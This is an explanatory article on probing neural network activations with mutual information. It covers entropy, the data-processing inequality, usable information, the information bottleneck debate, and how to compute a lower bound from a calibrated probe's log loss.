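# Measuring what neural network activations encode with mutual information, and where the measure saturates

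## Probes, activations and mutual information

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set in training, and outputs a new list. The numbers in these lists are the network's activations. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own list, or vector, at every layer. Meta's Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 vectors, or about 1.3 million activations.

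The meaning of a network's activations can't be seen by looking at the numbers, so researchers usually train a probe to find out what they encode. The researcher picks a property, such as whether a statement is true, and collects examples with known answers, called labels. She runs each example through the network and saves the vector of activations at one layer, called the representation. She then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the representation, and tests it on examples she held back. Training changes only the probe's weights. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) stresses that the resulting score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the network.

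Most probes are linear. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) gives the standard form, softmax(W·h + b), where h is the activation vector, W and b are learned weights, and softmax turns the results into one probability per label. With two labels this is logistic regression, which can separate them only with a flat boundary. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the usual method of training one logistic regression per layer on 80% of the examples and testing it on the other 20%, with labels such as the kind of arithmetic operation in a reasoning step. It also gives the usual warning that a probe tests whether information is present, not whether the model uses it.

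### Why "how much"

Finding information in a network's activations doesn't show much on its own. Belinkov reviews several studies in which probes decoded a good deal even from networks with random weights. So researchers mostly want to compare layers, or a model before and after training. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical case, a probe that Bürger and colleagues built in 2024 to separate true statements from false ones. The middle layers of small models gave the best predictions, and at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B the probe, after some preprocessing, classified 94% of test statements correctly.

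Whether a score of 94% is high depends on what it is compared with. Belinkov asks the same question about a hypothetical score of 87.8. The answer also depends on the kind of score, and three kinds are common.

- Accuracy is the share of test examples for which the probe picks the right label.
- Log loss, or cross-entropy, is the average of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability that the probe gave to the right label, so a confident mistake costs a great deal.
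- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. As *LxCIM* (2025) explains, 0.5 is chance and 1 means that some threshold separates the two classes perfectly.

A probe can score well on accuracy and AUROC but poorly on log loss. For example, a probe that always gives probability 0.6 to the right answer has an accuracy of 100% and an AUROC of 1, but its log loss is 0.74 bit, not far below the 1 bit it would get by giving each answer probability 0.5. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) describes this pattern of high AUROC and poor log loss as correct ranking with poor calibration.

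None of the three is an amount of information, though log loss can be converted into one by subtracting it from the label's entropy, which gives the cross-entropy bound. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that the natural way to formalize how much a representation encodes about a label is the mutual information between the two.

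### Entropy and mutual information in one table

The measure comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, where the unit also has its name, bits, on a suggestion by J. W. Tukey. Learning that an event of probability p has happened yields log₂(1/p) bits, so rare events yield more. Entropy is the average of that quantity over everything that could happen:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) · log₂(1/p(y))

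A label with two equally common values has an entropy of 1 bit. If one value occurs 90% of the time, the entropy drops to 0.47 bits, because always guessing that value would be right nine times in ten. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 gives the entropy in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

The letter H has two meanings in this field. H(·) denotes entropy and H alone denotes the representation, so H(H) is the entropy of the representation.

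Suppose half of a set of statements are true, and the representation is a single artificial neuron that is either on or off. The table gives the share of statements in each combination of truth value and neuron state.

| | Neuron on | Neuron off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| False | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Before anyone looks at the neuron, the uncertainty about the label is H(Y) = 1 bit. If the neuron is on, the statement is true with probability 0.9, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.9·log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1·log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bit. If it is off, the same sum applies with true and false swapped. The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is the conditional entropy, H(Y|H) = 0.469 bit. Mutual information is the difference:

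I(Y;H) = H(Y) − H(Y|H) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bit

A neuron that allows a correct guess 90% of the time supplies only a little over half of the available bit. In *CS5275 Lecture 8*, Scarlett (2025) shows that when the classes are balanced and the reading is wrong with probability δ, the mutual information is 1 minus the entropy of a δ-to-(1−δ) split. An error rate of 1% gives 0.919 bits, and 0.1% gives 0.989 bits.

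These quantities are averages, so a single observation can still increase uncertainty. A lecture appendix, *Computation of the conditional entropy*, gives an example in which the initial uncertainty is 0.544 bit. The observation removes all the uncertainty three times in four, but otherwise leaves two equally likely outcomes, which raises it to 1 bit. The average still falls to 0.25 bit, because Shannon proved that knowing one variable never increases the average uncertainty about another.

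### Two limits on the number

Conditional entropy cannot be negative for a discrete variable. It follows that I(Y;H) cannot exceed H(Y). Mutual information is also symmetric (the label reduces uncertainty about the representation by exactly as much as the reverse), so for discrete variables

I(Y;H) ≤ min(H(Y), H(H))

In probing, the label's entropy, H(Y), nearly always sets the limit on mutual information. If 10,000 equally likely inputs each produce a different vector, H(H) is about 13.3 bits, while a true-or-false label has at most 1 bit. A set of 17 part-of-speech tags has at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, and in practice less, since nouns are far more common than interjections. Pimentel and colleagues point out that although activations look continuous, a model can produce only countably many vectors from sentences, because there are only countably many sentences. The ceiling at H(Y)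 holds even without that argument, since it requires only that the label be discrete.

The other limit concerns depth. If a later layer is computed entirely from an earlier one, it cannot contain more information about the label:

I(Y; later layer) ≤ I(Y; earlier layer)

A later layer can't carry more information about the label than an earlier one. This is the data-processing inequality. Scarlett proves it by considering both layers together. They carry at least as much information about the label as the later layer alone, but no more than the earlier layer alone, because the earlier layer determines the later one.

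In a language model, the data processing inequality applies to everything a layer passes on, but a probe often reads the vector of only one token. That vector can gain information from layer to layer because the model mixes in information from other tokens. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), for example, probes predict how many tokens a model has still to write. Their error is high in the early layers, falls mostly through the middle third and then levels off. The probe does badly at the very first stage, where the vector depends only on the current token. These results don't violate the inequality, because the information was already in the rest of the text.

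The inequality does apply to the text as a whole, and Pimentel and colleagues concluded from it that, by this measure, a network adds no information by processing a sentence. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes its vectors from the sentence, so they cannot hold more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If no two sentences share the same vectors, which is a mild assumption, the vectors hold exactly as much. This calls into question the purpose of comparing layers. One response is later work on usable information, the part that a stated family of probes can extract.

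### Where linear probes came from

The puzzle is older than BERT. Belinkov traces probing to Köhn and to Gupta and colleagues, who in 2015 trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight asked what syntax a translation network learns, and how much. Alain and Bengio, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), applied the idea to image recognition and gave the probe its name and usual linear form. They compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places at once without disturbing what they measure.

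"Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes" starts from the data-processing inequality. If the task is to tell whether a photograph of the savannah contains a lion, the pixels hold at most one bit of information about the answer, and no layer can add to it. The paper describes each layer as having "less" information than the one before, but the inequality also allows the amount to stay the same. This raises the question of why a network needs layers.

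They answered with a picture of a lion beside a hex dump of a lion image (the file's raw contents printed as hexadecimal digits). They say the hex dump contains more information than the picture, but a person who needs to get away from the lion can use only the picture. On this account, a network puts information it already has into a form that a simple classifier can read.

The experiments fitted that account. On ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 categories, a linear probe misclassified 99% of validation images at the input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The error rose only once along the way, by one percentage point. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image to keep the probes small, so the probe at the input received three numbers, one per colour, while the probe at the last block received 2,048. Some of the improvement must come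 from these extra inputs. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six consecutive blocks that all have 1,024 channels, so wider layers cannot explain all of it.

A smaller result makes the point more sharply, I think it is fair to say, than the famous one.

In an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the probe error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in the later layers. The network's random weights cannot add information about the digits, but they made the digits easier for the probe to classify.

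The steady improvement with depth that Alain and Bengio found is not a general rule. They probed image classifiers for the same categories that training pushes the last layer to separate. A language model is usually trained for something else, such as predicting the next token, and the property of interest may be easiest to read from another layer. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that in nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested 25 mostly small text models on 13 datasets, and in 42.2% of the classification runs the best layer was in the first third of the network. The best layer also depended on how they read the vectors. When they averaged the vectors of all tokens, 61.1% of runs peaked early, and when they read a special summary token instead, 66.8% peaked late.

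Researchers train a probe on each layer and keep the layer that scores highest. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, trains one probe per layer to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and keeps the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set. This works well enough when the layers' scores are far apart, but they may be close when the label is easy to predict. In the on-off table above, 0.99 bit out of a possible 1 corresponds to about one error in 1,160 statements. Cutting the errors to a tenth of that would add less than 0.01 bit, an early sign of saturation. Two layers that both score about 0.99 bit may therefore have quite different error rates.

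## Choosing which mutual information to measure

A probing experiment has three variables: the label Y, the representation H and the probe's output Ŷ. Each pair has its own mutual information, and two scores in bits are comparable only if they measure the same quantity.

- I(Y;H), between label and representation, is how much an ideal decoder could learn about the label from the activations.
- I(Y;Ŷ), between label and probe output, is how much someone could learn about the label from the probe's answers alone.
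- I(Ŷ;H), between probe output and representation, is how far the activations settle what the probe will answer.

Most people who train probes want I(Y;H), the mutual information between the label Y and the activations H. I(Y;Ŷ), which uses the probe's prediction Ŷ in place of the activations, is easier to compute and never larger than I(Y;H). I(Ŷ;H) doesn't involve the label, so a useless probe can score as high on it as a perfect one.

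### What the probe's answers lose

Suppose half of a set of statements are true, and the representation is a single neuron with four equally common levels of activity. From the highest level to the lowest, 99%, 70%, 30% and 1% of the statements are true. The remaining uncertainty about the label is 0.081 bit at the highest and lowest levels and 0.881 bit at the two middle levels, which averages 0.481 bit. The label has 1 bit of uncertainty before the neuron is observed, so I(Y;H) is 1 − 0.481 = 0.519 bit.

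A probe that outputs "true" at the upper two levels and "false" at the lower two is correct 84.5% of the time, which makes I(Y;Ŷ) 0.378 bit. The missing 0.141 bit is lost because the probe's output is the same at the 99% level as at the 70% level, so it doesn't distinguish a near-certain "true" from a doubtful one.

The data-processing inequality guarantees that the loss can only go in this direction. The probe computes its output from the representation and nothing else, so

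I(Y;Ŷ) ≤ I(Y;H)

for any fixed probe on new examples. The inequality still holds if the probe adds randomness of its own, provided the randomness has nothing to do with the label. A researcher can therefore treat I(Y;Ŷ) as a lower bound on I(Y;H), and can tighten it by keeping the probe's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. In the example, a probe that outputs the four probabilities 0.99, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.01 loses nothing, and I(Y;Ŷ) rises to the full 0.519 bit.

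I(Y;Ŷ) also doesn't depend on which class name each prediction carries. With two balanced classes, a probe that is always wrong scores 1 bit, the same as one that is always right, because reversing the wrong predictions recovers the correct labels.

### Why I(Ŷ;H) is trivial

By definition, I(Ŷ;H) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|H). A trained probe is normally deterministic, meaning that the same vector always produces the same answer. Once the vector is known no uncertainty about the answer remains, so H(Ŷ|H) is zero and

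I(Ŷ;H) = H(Ŷ)

The result is only the entropy of the probe's answers. A probe with random weights that has learned nothing still scores 1 bit, the maximum for a two-way answer, if its threshold is set so that it answers "true" to half of the inputs.

*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) gives an example of this for the output of a whole network. The inputs fall into four equally likely regions whose labels alternate between 0 and 1, and two networks each make a decision by thresholding their output at 0.5. Both decisions have 1 bit of mutual information with the input, but one matches the label perfectly and the other has no information about it.

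If the probe returns a score that varies continuously with the activations, H(Ŷ) is usually infinite, and so is I(Ŷ;H). This is easy to miss because the estimate from a finite test set is always finite. For 10,000 examples with different scores, it is log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, which depends only on the size of the test set.

A researcher can avoid the infinity by treating the probe's output as a random draw. If the probe gives "true" a probability of 0.7, Ŷ is "true" seven times in ten. Write p(h) for the probabilities that the probe assigns when the activation vector is h. Then

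I(Ŷ;H) = H(average of p(h)) − average of H(p(h))

The mutual information between the input and the probe's prediction is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. It is large when the probe is confident about each input but gives different answers to different inputs. The formula doesn't include the true label, so the probe's accuracy doesn't affect the value.

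The table shows how much a probe's confidence can differ from its correctness. It compares the sensible probe above with a meaningless one that outputs "true" at the neuron's highest and lowest levels and "false" at the two middle levels. Exactly half of the statements the meaningless probe labels true are true. Each probe has a version with fixed outputs and a version with sampled outputs. When sampling, the sensible probe uses the correct probabilities, and the meaningless one always assigns 99% probability to its fixed output.

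| Probe | I(Y;Ŷ), bits | I(Ŷ;H), bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, fixed answers | 0.378 | 1 |
| Sensible, sampled answers | 0.240 | 0.519 |
| Meaningless, fixed answers | 0 | 1 |
| Meaningless, sampled answers | 0 | 0.919 |

The meaningless probe scores higher than the sensible one, 0.919 bits to 0.519, because it is more confident. The 0.519 in the second row equals I(Y;H) because, when a probe's probabilities are exactly right, its sampled answers have the same statistical relationship to the activations as the real labels. But checking that the probabilities are right requires labels, and a researcher who has labels can estimate I(Y;H) from the probe's log loss instead.

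### Invertible maps leave I(Y;H) unchanged

I(Y;H) has a limitation of its own. Suppose someone transforms the representation in a way that they can undo exactly, for example by rotating it, rescaling it or scrambling it with a known key. By the data-processing inequality the transformation cannot add information about the label, and neither can undoing it. The amount must therefore be the same before and after:

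I(Y;f(H)) = I(Y;H) for any invertible f

This is convenient if the scale of the activations is arbitrary, but it also means that I(Y;H) is the same whether a flat boundary separates the classes or only a very complicated one does.

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, based an experiment on this property. Many methods for learning without labels train an encoder (a network that produces representations) to maximize an estimate of the mutual information between two views of the same data. Tschannen and colleagues used the top and bottom halves of handwritten digit images as the two views, and gave each half an encoder that is invertible whatever its weights. The true mutual information between the encoded halves therefore stayed constant throughout training, as did the information that the encoded top half carried about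 the digit.

They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify the digit from the encoded top half. Its accuracy on the raw pixels was about 85%. As the encoder trained, accuracy rose above that level and the estimate of mutual information also rose, although the true value couldn't change. Tschannen and colleagues concluded that the estimators are biased towards encoders that suit linear classification. In a second run, they trained an encoder of the same invertible design to make linear classification as hard as possible, and the classifier did worse than on raw pixels.

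They add a thought experiment. Compressing an image as a PNG file loses no information, but a linear classifier would probably do worse on the compressed bits than on the pixels. The experiments used small images and networks, which limits what they show about real training methods. Scale doesn't affect the conclusion that mutual information alone doesn't determine accuracy, though, since one pair of encoders with equal information and unequal accuracy is enough to prove it.

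### Information between the input and a layer

A fourth quantity, I(X;H), the mutual information between the network's input X and a layer's activations H, caused a long dispute. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked it during training and reported in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) that it falls in a late "compression phase", which they suggested could explain the success of deep learning. The idea came from the information bottleneck, a theory in which a good representation keeps what matters for the label and discards the rest of the input.

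Saxe and colleagues questioned in 2018 whether compression is a general phenomenon. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) reports that one response on the review site OpenReview said that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly".

A more basic problem is that I(X;H) has no useful value to estimate in an ordinary network. The network computes a layer's activations H from the input X without any randomness, so I(X;H) equals the entropy of the activations. Amjad and Geiger proved that if the input is continuous and the network uses common activation functions such as tanh or sigmoid, I(X;H) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. If the input is discrete, I(X;H) is finite but can change only when two inputs that had different activations come to share them, or the reverse. With tanh or sigmoid that almost never happens, so I(X;H) stays equal to the entropy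 of the input, whatever the network has learned.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) traced the rise and fall of the published curves to binning. Both sides in the dispute had divided each neuron's range into intervals, or bins, and treated activations in the same bins as identical. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation for the 2017 network, which had 4,096 equally likely inputs, and found that the curves depended on the width of the bins. With narrow bins, the curves flattened at 8.3 nats, the natural logarithm of 4,096.

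With wider bins, the calculation measures clustering. As training pushes the activations of similar inputs together, more activations fall in the same bins and the binned entropy drops. The drop reflects a real change in the geometry of the activations, but the amount of information stays the same.

Goldfeld and colleagues then made I(X;H) meaningful by adding random noise to every neuron as part of the network itself. Noise blurs activations that lie close together, so I(X;H) becomes finite and depends on the weights. A digit classifier made about 50 errors on its validation images with or without a small amount of noise. In the noisy version of the 2017 network, I(X;H) fell during training when inputs of the same class clustered. When they constrained the weights in a way that prevented the clustering, this compression almost vanished and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. They took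 this as a sign that compression may not cause good generalization. The comparison covers only one small task, so it weakens the original claim but doesn't settle the question.

Adding noise requires choosing a noise level. In a one-neuron example from the same paper, I(X;H) rose and then fell when the noise was low, but only rose when the noise was high. A value of I(X;H) therefore means little unless the noise level is reported with it.

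Binned estimates can also saturate at their maximum. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron on the digit classifier and got about 9.21 nats at every layer throughout training. This is the natural logarithm of 10,000, the number of images. The layers had so many neurons that nearly every image had its own combination of bins, even with two bins per neuron.

Most later papers accept that I(X;H) is degenerate and measure something else. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats binning as a way of adding noise. *InfoQ* (Akbulut, Shalby and colleagues, 2025) substitutes sliced mutual information, which is the average mutual information between random one-dimensional projections of the two variables.

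### The argument that every layer ties

I(Y;H) can't become infinite, because it can't exceed the entropy of the label. But it can be constant, as Pimentel and colleagues suggest when they conclude that BERT's vectors contain as much information about the label as the sentence does. The proof again relies on invertibility. If different sentences have different vectors, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors, so no information about the label is lost.

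Their assumption is stronger than the proof needs. They suppose that the vector of each token is unique to its sentence and position, which would make it possible to recover the whole sentence from the vector of one token. In that case I(Y;H) is the same at every layer where the token's vector already depends on the rest of the sentence. Training makes no difference to this, since random weights also give different vectors to different sentences. (They set aside the limited precision of real computer arithmetic.)

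They concluded that anyone who wants to estimate I(Y;H) should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it comes closest to the true value. This contradicted the common advice to keep probes simple. They also concluded, more damagingly, that a perfect probe would measure how far a sentence determines its parts of speech, which is a fact about the language and not about the network.

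The paper's experiments compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. BERT's vector identifies the word, so it must have at least as much information about the tag as the fastText vector. The gain, which is I(Y;H) for BERT minus I(Y;H) for fastText, therefore can't be negative. Yet the measured gain was positive in only five languages. In English, the probe's remaining uncertainty about the tag was 0.23 bit with BERT and 0.39 bit with fastText, but in Turkish it was 0.36 bit with BERT and 0.23 bit with fastText.

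Pimentel and colleagues attributed the negative gains to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data, even though they had trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. Their estimates therefore depended on both how much information there was and how easily a probe could find it. They acknowledged this and urged the field to develop a precise measure of "ease of extraction".

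Several replies took up the question of what probes should measure.

- One approach is to compare the probe with a control. Hewitt and Liang had proposed in 2019 to train the same probe on random labels, one for each word, and to subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. Pimentel and colleagues objected that this punishes probes for memorizing, which is a normal part of knowing a language. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) defends controls, and recommends them over plain cross-entropy for choosing a probe. It also reports that randomizing the labels and randomizing the representations are equivalent.
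- Another is to drop the assumption that the probe ever matches the true distribution. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines mutual information relative to an observer who has a limited amount of data and possibly a wrong model. Bayesian mutual information, as the paper calls it, doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, so a representation can have more of it than the sentence it came from.
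- Codelength, which counts the cost of learning the probe as well as its errors, is a related measure that a later section covers.

The reply that has spread furthest limits the kind of probe, and it appeared a little before the argument it answers.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of intercepted messages in code. According to Shannon's theory, the encrypted text has as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation would break the code. But someone who can't break the code can't use that information. The paper therefore defines information relative to a set of models 𝒱, called a predictive family, such as all linear probes or all networks of a certain design.

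Let f[h] be the probabilities that a model f gives to the labels when it sees the vector h, and f[∅] the probabilities it gives when it sees nothing. Then

H_𝒱(Y|H) = lowest average of log₂(1/f[H](Y)) over all f in 𝒱

H_𝒱(Y) = lowest average of log₂(1/f[∅](Y)) over all f in 𝒱

I_𝒱(H→Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y|H)

The first line is the best log loss the family can reach with the representation, and the second is the best it can reach without it. Usable information, or 𝒱-information, is how much the representation lowers this loss. The definition requires "optional ignorance", which means that a model in the family can always ignore its input. This ensures that usable information is never negative. A linear probe meets the condition by setting its weights to zero and keeping only its constant term.

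If 𝒱 contains every possible function, usable information is the same as Shannon's mutual information. A narrower family can only do worse, so for an ordinary probe and a discrete label

0 ≤ I_𝒱(H→Y) ≤ I(Y;H) ≤ H(Y)

A representation can have mutual information with a label even when the usable information for linear probes is zero. Suppose the representation H is two independent neurons, each on half of the time, and the label Y is "true" when exactly one of them is on. Together the neurons determine the label, so I(Y;H) is 1 bit. But a linear probe can't do better than giving each answer a probability of 0.5, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If we add a layer with a neuron that turns on when exactly one of the two is on, the usable information in that layer is 1 bit.

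The extra layer has created usable information, which is impossible for ordinary mutual information under the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues make the same point with RSA, a widely used form of encryption. A language model of reasonable size can extract almost no information from the encrypted text but a good deal from the decrypted text, so decryption increases usable information. Under this definition, it makes sense again to probe different layers. The definition also covers the lion and the hex dump from the previous section, and the invertible encoders of Tschannen and colleagues.

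Unlike ordinary mutual information, usable information has a direction, shown by the arrow in the formula. Some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse, so a family may predict Y well from H but predict H poorly from Y.

Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that for a family of limited complexity, the error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, as long as the models never assign a probability too close to zero. Estimates are less reliable for large families. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, measure usable information with fine-tuned language models and note that training is not guaranteed to find the best model in the family. If it doesn't, the estimate on fresh data will tend to be too low. The same applies to any large neural probe.

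### Which family of probes

A drawback of this definition is that the result depends on the choice of 𝒱. A family of very large networks brings back the problem that all layers tie, while a very small family may miss information the model itself could easily use.

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe should have the same design as the component of the network that takes the representation as input. The final layer of a language model usually applies a linear map followed by softmax, so a linear probe is the right choice there. A different probe may be right for earlier layers.

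They tested the principle on attention heads, the components that let a language model combine information from different tokens. Their probe has the same structure as an attention head but starts from random weights, and they train it to predict the grammatical tree of a sentence (which word depends on which). They estimate that the trees of English sentences contain 31.2 bits of information on average. The probe extracted 28.0 bits, or 90%, from BERT's best layer, layer 7. The figures for RoBERTa and ALBERT, two similar models, were 25.5 and 27.7 bits. A more restricted probe, of the type used in earlier studies, extracted only 23 bits from the best layer. An untrained model yielded much less than the trained ones.

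The percentages depend on the 31.2-bit figure, which is itself an estimate from a deep neural network. More importantly, they describe what BERT's attention heads could extract. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* found that none of BERT's own heads produced anything close to a grammatical tree, so it leaves open whether BERT uses that information.

The principle also doesn't always determine which probe to use. The vector at a middle layer of a language model passes to both attention heads and small feedforward networks, which could extract different amounts of information. For a label such as true or false, a linear probe is still a reasonable default if the reported result names the probe. "0.9 bit usable by a linear probe" is clearer than "0.9 bit of information", which could refer to several of the quantities in the table below.

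| Question | Quantity | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Could any decoder, however complex, recover the label? | I(Y;H) | Invertible maps don't change it, so it may be equal at every layer |
| How much can a stated kind of probe extract? | I_𝒱(H→Y) | It depends on the family of probes, which the result should name |
| How much could one component of the network extract? | I_𝒱(H→Y), with a probe built like that component | It doesn't show that the network uses the information |
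| How informative are this probe's answers about the label? | I(Y;Ŷ) | It is at most I(Y;H), and yes-or-no answers lower it |
| How varied and confident are this probe's answers? | I(Ŷ;H), with sampled answers | It has nothing to do with correctness, and with fixed answers it is just H(Ŷ) |
| How much does the representation add to a simpler one, such as fixed word vectors? | The gain: I(Y;H) minus the same quantity for the simpler one | Estimates can be negative even where the true gain can't |
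| How finely does the representation distinguish inputs? | I(X;H), with noise in the network | Without noise it is infinite or nearly always constant, and with noise it depends on the amount |

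## Computing the estimate from a trained probe

Any probe that outputs probabilities gives a lower bound on I(Y;H), the mutual information between the label and the representation. The bound is the label's entropy minus the probe's average log loss on examples it didn't see in training:

I(Y;H) ≥ H(Y) − held-out log loss

In practice the calculation takes seven steps.

1. Split the examples into a training set, a calibration set and a test set. Keep related examples together, such as the tokens of one sentence or two wordings of one statement.
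2. Estimate the label entropy H(Y) from how often each label occurs.
3. Train the probe on the training set by minimizing its log loss.
4. Calibrate the probe on the calibration set, so that answers to which it gives a probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time.
5. Measure the average log loss on the test set.
6. Subtract it from H(Y), with both numbers in the same unit.
7. Attach a confidence interval.

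Suppose the label has two equally common values and the test loss is 0.20. Most software uses natural logarithms, so this is 0.20 nats. Dividing by 0.693 converts it to 0.289 bits, and the bound is 1 − 0.289 = 0.711 bits. Someone who forgot to convert the loss would report 0.80 bits.

### Why the loss gives a lower bound

Barber and Agakov derived the bound in *The IM Algorithm* (2003) as a way to choose how to encode signals for a noisy channel. Their decoder predicts the original signal from the channel's output, just as a probe predicts the label from the activations.

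Take a single activation vector h. Write p(y|h) for the true probability of label y given that vector, and q(y|h) for the probability that the probe states. The average loss at h splits into two sums:

Σ p(y|h)·log₂(1/q(y|h)) = Σ p(y|h)·log₂(1/p(y|h)) + Σ p(y|h)·log₂(p(y|h)/q(y|h))

The sum of p·log₂(1/p) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once h is known. The sum of p·log₂(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from stating q when the truth is p. It can't be negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x. Setting x = q/p and averaging with weights p gives Σ p·ln(q/p) ≤ Σ q − Σ p = 0, and reversing the sign gives a KL divergence of at least zero.

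Averaging over all vectors turns the remaining uncertainty into H(Y|H). Subtracting the whole loss from H(Y) then gives

H(Y) − log loss = I(Y;H) − average KL(p‖q)

The bound therefore falls short of the mutual information by exactly the average KL divergence between the true and the predicted label probabilities. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) repeats the proof and adds that the bound is exact if and only if the two sets of probabilities agree almost everywhere. (It describes the entropy term as the entropy of both variables together, but its own proof uses the entropy of the predicted variable alone, which is the correct one.)

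On held-out data, a low loss requires both a representation rich in information and a probe that has learned the task well, because the KL divergence can only add to the loss. A high loss is ambiguous, since the representation may lack the information or the probe may have failed to find it. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* rearranges the same equation but treats the rich representation and the well-trained probe as alternative explanations for a low loss.

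The probe can't also give an upper bound to resolve this. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) gives an upper bound from the same family, but computing it requires the probability density of the activations for each label, which isn't available for a real network.

A researcher can repair part of the gap between the bound and the information in the representation. Amjad and Geiger derive the bound in two stages, from the representation to the classifier's output and from the output to the loss, and conclude that the loss tracks the information in the output more closely than the information in the representation. The four-level neuron from the previous section, which carries 0.519 bit about the label, shows the combined effect of the two stages. Suppose the probe that gives only yes-or-no answers always assigns 99% probability to its answer.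 It is right 84.5% of the time, so its log loss is 1.042 bits and the bound is −0.042 bit.

Of the total gap of 0.561 bit, 0.141 bit comes from the yes-or-no answers, and no later adjustment can recover it. The other 0.420 bit comes from overconfidence. If the probe assigned its answers a probability of 84.5% instead of 99%, the bound would rise to 0.378 bit with the same answers.

### Entropy, splits and training

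The label entropy and the test loss must be calculated for the same mix of labels. Suppose 90% of the test statements are true, but a researcher assumes balanced classes and uses an entropy of 1 bit. A probe that ignores the activations and always gives "true" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.469 bit, so subtracting the loss from the entropy leaves 0.531 bit of apparent information. The correct entropy is also 0.469 bit, which makes the bound zero.

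One way to avoid this mistake is to compute the entropy as a loss too. Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction*, use mutual information to detect whether an attacker could infer a secret from something observable, such as how long a server takes to respond. They estimate the entropy as the loss of a constant predictor that always outputs the class frequencies, then subtract the classifier's loss from it. They use 70% of each dataset for training and 30% for testing, and set aside 30% of the training part for validation.

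The probe can be trained with ordinary log loss. H(Y) doesn't depend on the probe, so minimizing log loss on the training set raises the bound as far as the probe's design and the data allow. The bound holds only on examples the probe wasn't trained on, because a probe can memorize its training labels.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* reports a sweep of more than 10,000 configurations of small neural probes trained to predict parts of speech from a multilingual version of BERT. When the probes were judged against control tasks, stopping before about 24,000 training steps could hurt them, while training for much longer helped little. A small weight decay, which penalizes large weights, was beneficial.

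### Calibration

Calibration matters most when a probe makes few errors, because log loss punishes a confident error so heavily. Consider a probe for two balanced classes that is right 99% of the time. If it always states 99% confidence, its loss is

0.99·log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01·log₂(1/0.01) = 0.014 + 0.066 = 0.081 bit

and the bound is 0.919 bits. If it gives the same answers but always states 99.99%, the correct answers cost almost nothing, but each error costs 13.3 bits instead of 6.6. The loss rises to 0.133 bit and the bound drops to 0.867 bits. Accuracy and AUROC don't register the difference.

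The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the probe's scores by a constant T before the softmax. The researcher chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set. For the overconfident probe, the best T is about 2, which turns 99.99% into 99%. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the score, so it can correct a probe that favors one class. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any non-decreasing step function from the probe's probabilities to corrected ones. However, it needs more data, and it can assign a probability of exactly 0 to a label that then occurs, which makes the log loss infinite. Researchers can prevent this by limiting the corrected probabilities to a range, such as 0.001 to 0.999, that they fix before looking at the test set.

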